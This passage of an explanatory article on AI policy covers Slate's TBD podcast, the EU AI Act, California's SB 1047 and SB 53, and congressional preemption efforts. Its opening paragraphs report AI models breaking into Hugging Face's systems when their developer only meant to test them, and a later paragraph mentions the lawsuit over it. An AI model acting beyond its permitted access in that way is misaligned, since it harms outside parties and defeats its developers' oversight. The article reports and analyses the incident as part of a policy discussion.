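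Neither incident required the software to have a physical body. Hospitals, banks and power grids depend on software, so a program that can break into other computers could do physical harm through them. It could also persuade or pay people to act for it. Two of Hao's examples from 2023 already involved software with physical effects. Software controls self-driving cars directly, and in the wrongful arrests police acted on software's output.

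The incidents show that AI models can break into an outside company's computers when their developer only meant to test them, which removes one of Hao's reasons for treating the larger fear, that AI could destroy humanity, as remote. They are not evidence that AI systems want to do so, and OpenAI and Hugging Face worked together to investigate and repair the damage.

### Whose AI, and where

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to the breach by saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", Axios reported. Hao had also complained about secrecy near the end of her interview. Companies hide details of their AI to stay ahead of competitors, she said, and OpenAI also argues that disclosure would be dangerous. The public knows that AI has a large effect on society, but not whose AI is used where.

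If you don't know which system your doctor used, you can't judge how far to trust the result or know whom to complain to when something goes wrong. Hao argues that the same lack of information prevents regulators from writing sensible rules for particular uses or for the whole supply chain.

She may overstate this a little. A legislature can ban discrimination in hiring without knowing which company's software an employer uses. Enforcing the ban is harder, because someone has to find the software and show that it caused the unfair decision. Biden's order would not have filled this gap. The Commerce Department would have learned that a company was training a very large model, but not that a hospital had started to use it. Hao advised listeners to ask questions themselves, such as what AI a child's school or the local government uses and who made it.

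### The EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closer to requiring the information Hao wanted. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. Chatbots complicated this because one model has many uses, a problem Senator Hirono had described in May 2023.

In the last weeks of negotiation, France, Germany and Italy wanted makers of general-purpose models to follow codes of conduct instead of detailed legal duties. They called this "mandatory self-regulation". Reuters reported their position on 18 November 2023, the day after OpenAI's board fired Altman. But the agreement of 8 December included legal duties for these models.

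The Act became law in 2024. The table shows its main categories and when the duties begin, after an amendment in 2026.

| Category | Examples | Main requirement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work | Companies and governments may not use it | February 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, credit scoring, policing | Risk controls, documentation, human oversight | December 2027, originally August 2026 |
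| High-risk products | AI safety parts in lifts and toys | Similar duties, alongside product-safety law | August 2028, originally August 2027 |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 for most duties |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | No new duties for most systems | None |

General-purpose models have separate rules, which took effect in August 2025. Their makers must give technical information to businesses that build products on them. Makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, must also assess serious risks and report incidents. Fines for breaking the Act's prohibitions can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

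The high-risk rules are the most relevant to Hao's complaint. Providers of many high-risk systems must register them in an EU database, and employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. Regulators would then have a much better idea of whose AI is being used and where, though they still wouldn't know about every use.

TBD did not cover the agreement. Slate lists the episode of 8 December 2023 as being about Spotify, and the next three were about Elon Musk's suit against Media Matters, Shein's plan to sell shares, and airport security. The show focuses on American news, and most of the Act was years from taking effect. But the Act applies to American companies that sell AI in Europe, including OpenAI, and it sets binding rules on several questions that O'Leary had put to her guests.

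The EU then postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have begun. The Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards to show them how to comply, and these were not ready. That is a reasonable concern, but the delay means job applicants and borrowers must wait another sixteen months for protections the EU had already agreed to give them.

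A law can lose force without being repealed, but the EU's delay took about eight months and needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, while Trump ended Biden's order with a signature. The amendment also made the Act stricter in one way, by banning AI apps that create nude images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and TBD has covered the problem in at least three episodes.

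## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over state AI laws

In 2024, while Biden's order was still in force, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which went further than any president could go alone. The bill, by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, would have legally required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. TBD covered it on 25 August 2024, three days before the State Assembly passed it.

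### "Who's Going to Regulate AI?"

O'Leary's guest is Rachael Myrow, who covers Silicon Valley for the San Francisco public radio station KQED. The episode opens with AI-made images in that year's presidential election. A week earlier, Donald Trump had posted some that appeared to show Taylor Swift's fans supporting him. Such images do not alarm Myrow, and O'Leary moves on to the state bill, which dealt with much larger dangers.

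Slate presents it as a puzzle that national politicians took the same side as AI companies on the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and Wiener are both Democrats who represented San Francisco, she in Congress and he in the state Senate. Yet nine days before the episode, she called his bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Eight other California Democrats in the House had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it if it passed.

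One possible reason is that these companies are important employers and political donors in California. But the eight members also objected that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes at the expense of present harms such as discrimination and disinformation, and that federal testing standards should come first. One of them, Scott Peters, co-sponsored a federal bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2026, so he, at least, seems to have opposed SB 1047 in particular rather than all regulation of those risks.

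Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and the computing cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million.

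An earlier version had no such price test. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, a model could also qualify by being about as capable as one above the computing threshold. The final bill was easier to apply because a developer could check its spending instead of predicting what a model would be able to do.

The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of similar gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

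Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to shut it down promptly
- write a safety and security protocol, setting out how the company would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown
- put senior staff in charge of following the protocol, and publish a copy with any trade secrets or dangerous details removed.

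After training, the developer could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The developer would also have to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, who could demand the full protocol and the audit report.

The bill would have let employees tell the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules or that a model was too dangerous. The company could not have stopped or punished them. This would have helped outsiders learn about problems that a company's published documents left out.

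The Attorney General could sue developers who broke the law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers could be liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The penalty for a first such violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if the computing cost $100 million.

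### Open models, start-ups and liability

Some companies, including Meta, publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download and change them. Opponents feared that SB 1047 would make these companies responsible for what other people did with the copies, and that the companies would stop publishing the weights.

The duty of care was harder to reconcile with open release than the shutdown rule, which applied only to copies that the developer controlled. The duty covered "derivatives" of a model, including unmodified copies and some that other people had altered. Before publishing weights, a company would have had to consider how easily someone could remove the safeguards and use the model to help make a weapon. That is a real burden, but a company should assess this risk before release because it cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

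Start-ups also worried about the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose AI start-up had raised $230 million, argued that it would harm American innovation. Wiener responded by pointing to the bill's cost threshold. Companies that spent less than $100 million on training a model would have had no duties as developers, and few start-ups could spend that much. However, many start-ups build products on open models from large companies, so they could still have suffered if the bill had led those companies to publish less.

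Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, raised concerns about liability in a debate with Nathan Calvin on The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Calvin said everyone already has a duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm. If a model caused a catastrophe, he said, there was a "very real argument" that victims could sue its developer under existing negligence law. The bill borrowed the term "reasonable care" from that law partly to remind companies of it. He thought Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, had led software companies to believe, wrongly, that nobody could sue them.

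If Calvin was right, the bill changed less than its opponents feared. Its main additions were written plans, audits and a public official who could act on an imminent threat instead of waiting for victims to sue. But nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable care for a technology this new, so even a careful company could worry about becoming the first test case.

### A matter for Congress?

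Many opponents also said Congress should make these rules. A model released in California is available in every other state, so a California law would affect the whole country. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech predicted that SB 1047, if Newsom signed it, would become a de facto national standard alongside Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems.

Wiener replied that California had led before on data privacy and net neutrality, and that Congress was in "continuing paralysis" over technology. David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, said on a Lawfare podcast while the bill was pending that AI laws would become harder to pass as more people joined the debate. Congress had still not passed a general AI law more than two years later.

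### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but he wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public.

His stated objection was that the bill regulated models by size and cost. He said smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". The bill would also apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, even if no one used the system for important decisions or with sensitive data.

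Newsom had a point about small models. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the minimum training cost of $100 million would have changed only with inflation. The bill would therefore not have covered a model that was cheap to train, even if it was good at designing pathogens. This was a reason to add such models to the bill rather than to leave the large ones without rules.

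His complaint about basic functions is weaker. The bill required the developer to find out whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, which depends on what the model can do rather than on what most customers use it for. It did not set separate standards for each task a model performs, such as summarising an email.

Senator Scott Wiener said the governor had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and had not offered this advice while the bill could still be changed. He added that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might appear quickly.

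### SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on new rules. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more disclosure, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
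| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it and hire an outside auditor | Publish it and follow it |
| Release | Not if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | After publishing a report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Incidents | Report to the Attorney General | Report to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days |
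| Whistleblowers | No retaliation | No retaliation |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It still uses the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised, so that objection cannot have been decisive. The larger change is that SB 53 mostly requires a company to explain its precautions, keep its own promises and report serious failures, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state sue a company for releasing a model that was too dangerous. Under SB 53, a company can probably comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

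This is still better than the voluntary commitments of 2023, because companies can now be fined for breaking a published promise, though $1 million is a small sum to a company worth hundreds of billions.

In November 2026, four months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over cybersecurity incidents. He alleges that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office. SB 1047 would have addressed this kind of danger more directly. Its ban on use and release exempted reasonable evaluation, but its duties to secure a model and be able to shut it down began before training. The bill would also have let Bonta demand the full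 safety protocol before anything went wrong.

### "ChatGOP?" and the fight over state laws

Before SB 53 became law, Republicans in Washington tried to stop states from enforcing laws like it. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz championed a Senate version that tied the moratorium to federal broadband money.

Supporters of the moratorium said that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones, and slow the country in its competition with China. But the moratorium would have blocked state rules without putting federal rules in their place. Some Republicans disliked it because they wanted to keep state laws that protected children or musicians, and others because they objected to Washington overruling the states. In June, Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* described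 growing nervousness on the right about what might go wrong with AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass the moratorium, this time through the annual defence bill. In a letter to congressional leaders dated 26 November and published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), opponents objected to both this attempt and an executive order the White House was planning. Lawmakers left the moratorium out of the bill.

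TBD covered the dispute on 7 December 2025 in "ChatGOP?". The guest, Gerrit De Vynck of the Washington Post, discussed Trump's push to remove AI rules and the resistance within his party. De Vynck also appeared that day in *Why Trump’s Got A Big AI Problem* (2025), an episode of a Crooked Media podcast. Its producers wrote that Republican doubts were preventing Trump from getting rid of "what little AI regulation exists".

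Four days later Trump signed his order. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband funding. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

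He needed Congress because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, normally requires a statute or an agency rule made under one. The Justice Department could ask judges to strike down SB 53, but until it won, developers had to comply. New York's governor signed a similar law on advanced models later that month.

### "How to Rein in ICE and A.I."

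The spring 2026 interview with Representative Summer Lee, a Democrat from the Pittsburgh area, focused on regulating the use of AI by police and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In its description of the episode, Slate mentions growing evidence of bias and says Lee wants to avoid "recreating our historical biases".

When police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than others, they record more arrests there, even if people elsewhere commit as many crimes. AI trained on those records will recommend more patrols in the same place, and the new arrests will seem to confirm the recommendation. In 2019 NIST found that many facial recognition programs produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. A false match can lead police or immigration officers to detain the wrong person.

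SB 1047 would have done little about either problem, since the software involved is usually far below its threshold and the harm falls on one person at a time. States and cities can limit the software local police use, as Pittsburgh did for facial recognition and predictive policing in 2020. They have much less power over ICE because a state cannot tell a federal agency how to do its job. Lee's "guardrails" for immigration enforcement would therefore have to come mainly from Congress, the courts or the administration itself.

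Slate also mentions the industry's spending against regulation. The best-known example is Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes candidates who favour strict state AI laws. In February 2026, however, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

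### Preemption in late 2026

In 2026, members of Congress began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state ones. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Illinois legislators had just passed their own bill on advanced models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

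A guide from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists two other California laws, neither limited to catastrophic risks, that the draft would have wholly or partly overridden. One requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. Under the draft, only the most advanced developers would have had to publish such information. The other requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would have replaced that rule with voluntary standards written by NIST.

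On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats and 98 Republicans) asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They argued that it would limit what they could do while AI was advancing quickly.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the June draft and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with four co-sponsors, including Peters (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would override state law only on the catastrophic risks it regulates. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had criticised the June draft, now supports the bill. SB 53 would probably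 lose much of its force, because it mainly covers catastrophic risk.

This is more reasonable than the moratorium, since companies would get one set of rules and the public would still have some protection. Its value depends on how strict the federal rules are. If they were weaker than California's, or if Congress failed to update them, states could not pass their own laws to make up for it.

Senators were discussing a stronger draft bill that would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care had been central to SB 1047, which Pelosi and her colleagues opposed.

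Neither effort has produced a law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action as of September. The Senate talks stalled that month. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz, who was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, said there was no bipartisan agreement and that a committee could take up a bill only after the November election.

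Democrats then won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the states' differing laws to remain but thinks the result could bring a federal standard. Trump can still veto one. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that Trump's veto power could push the new Congress towards lighter rules. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
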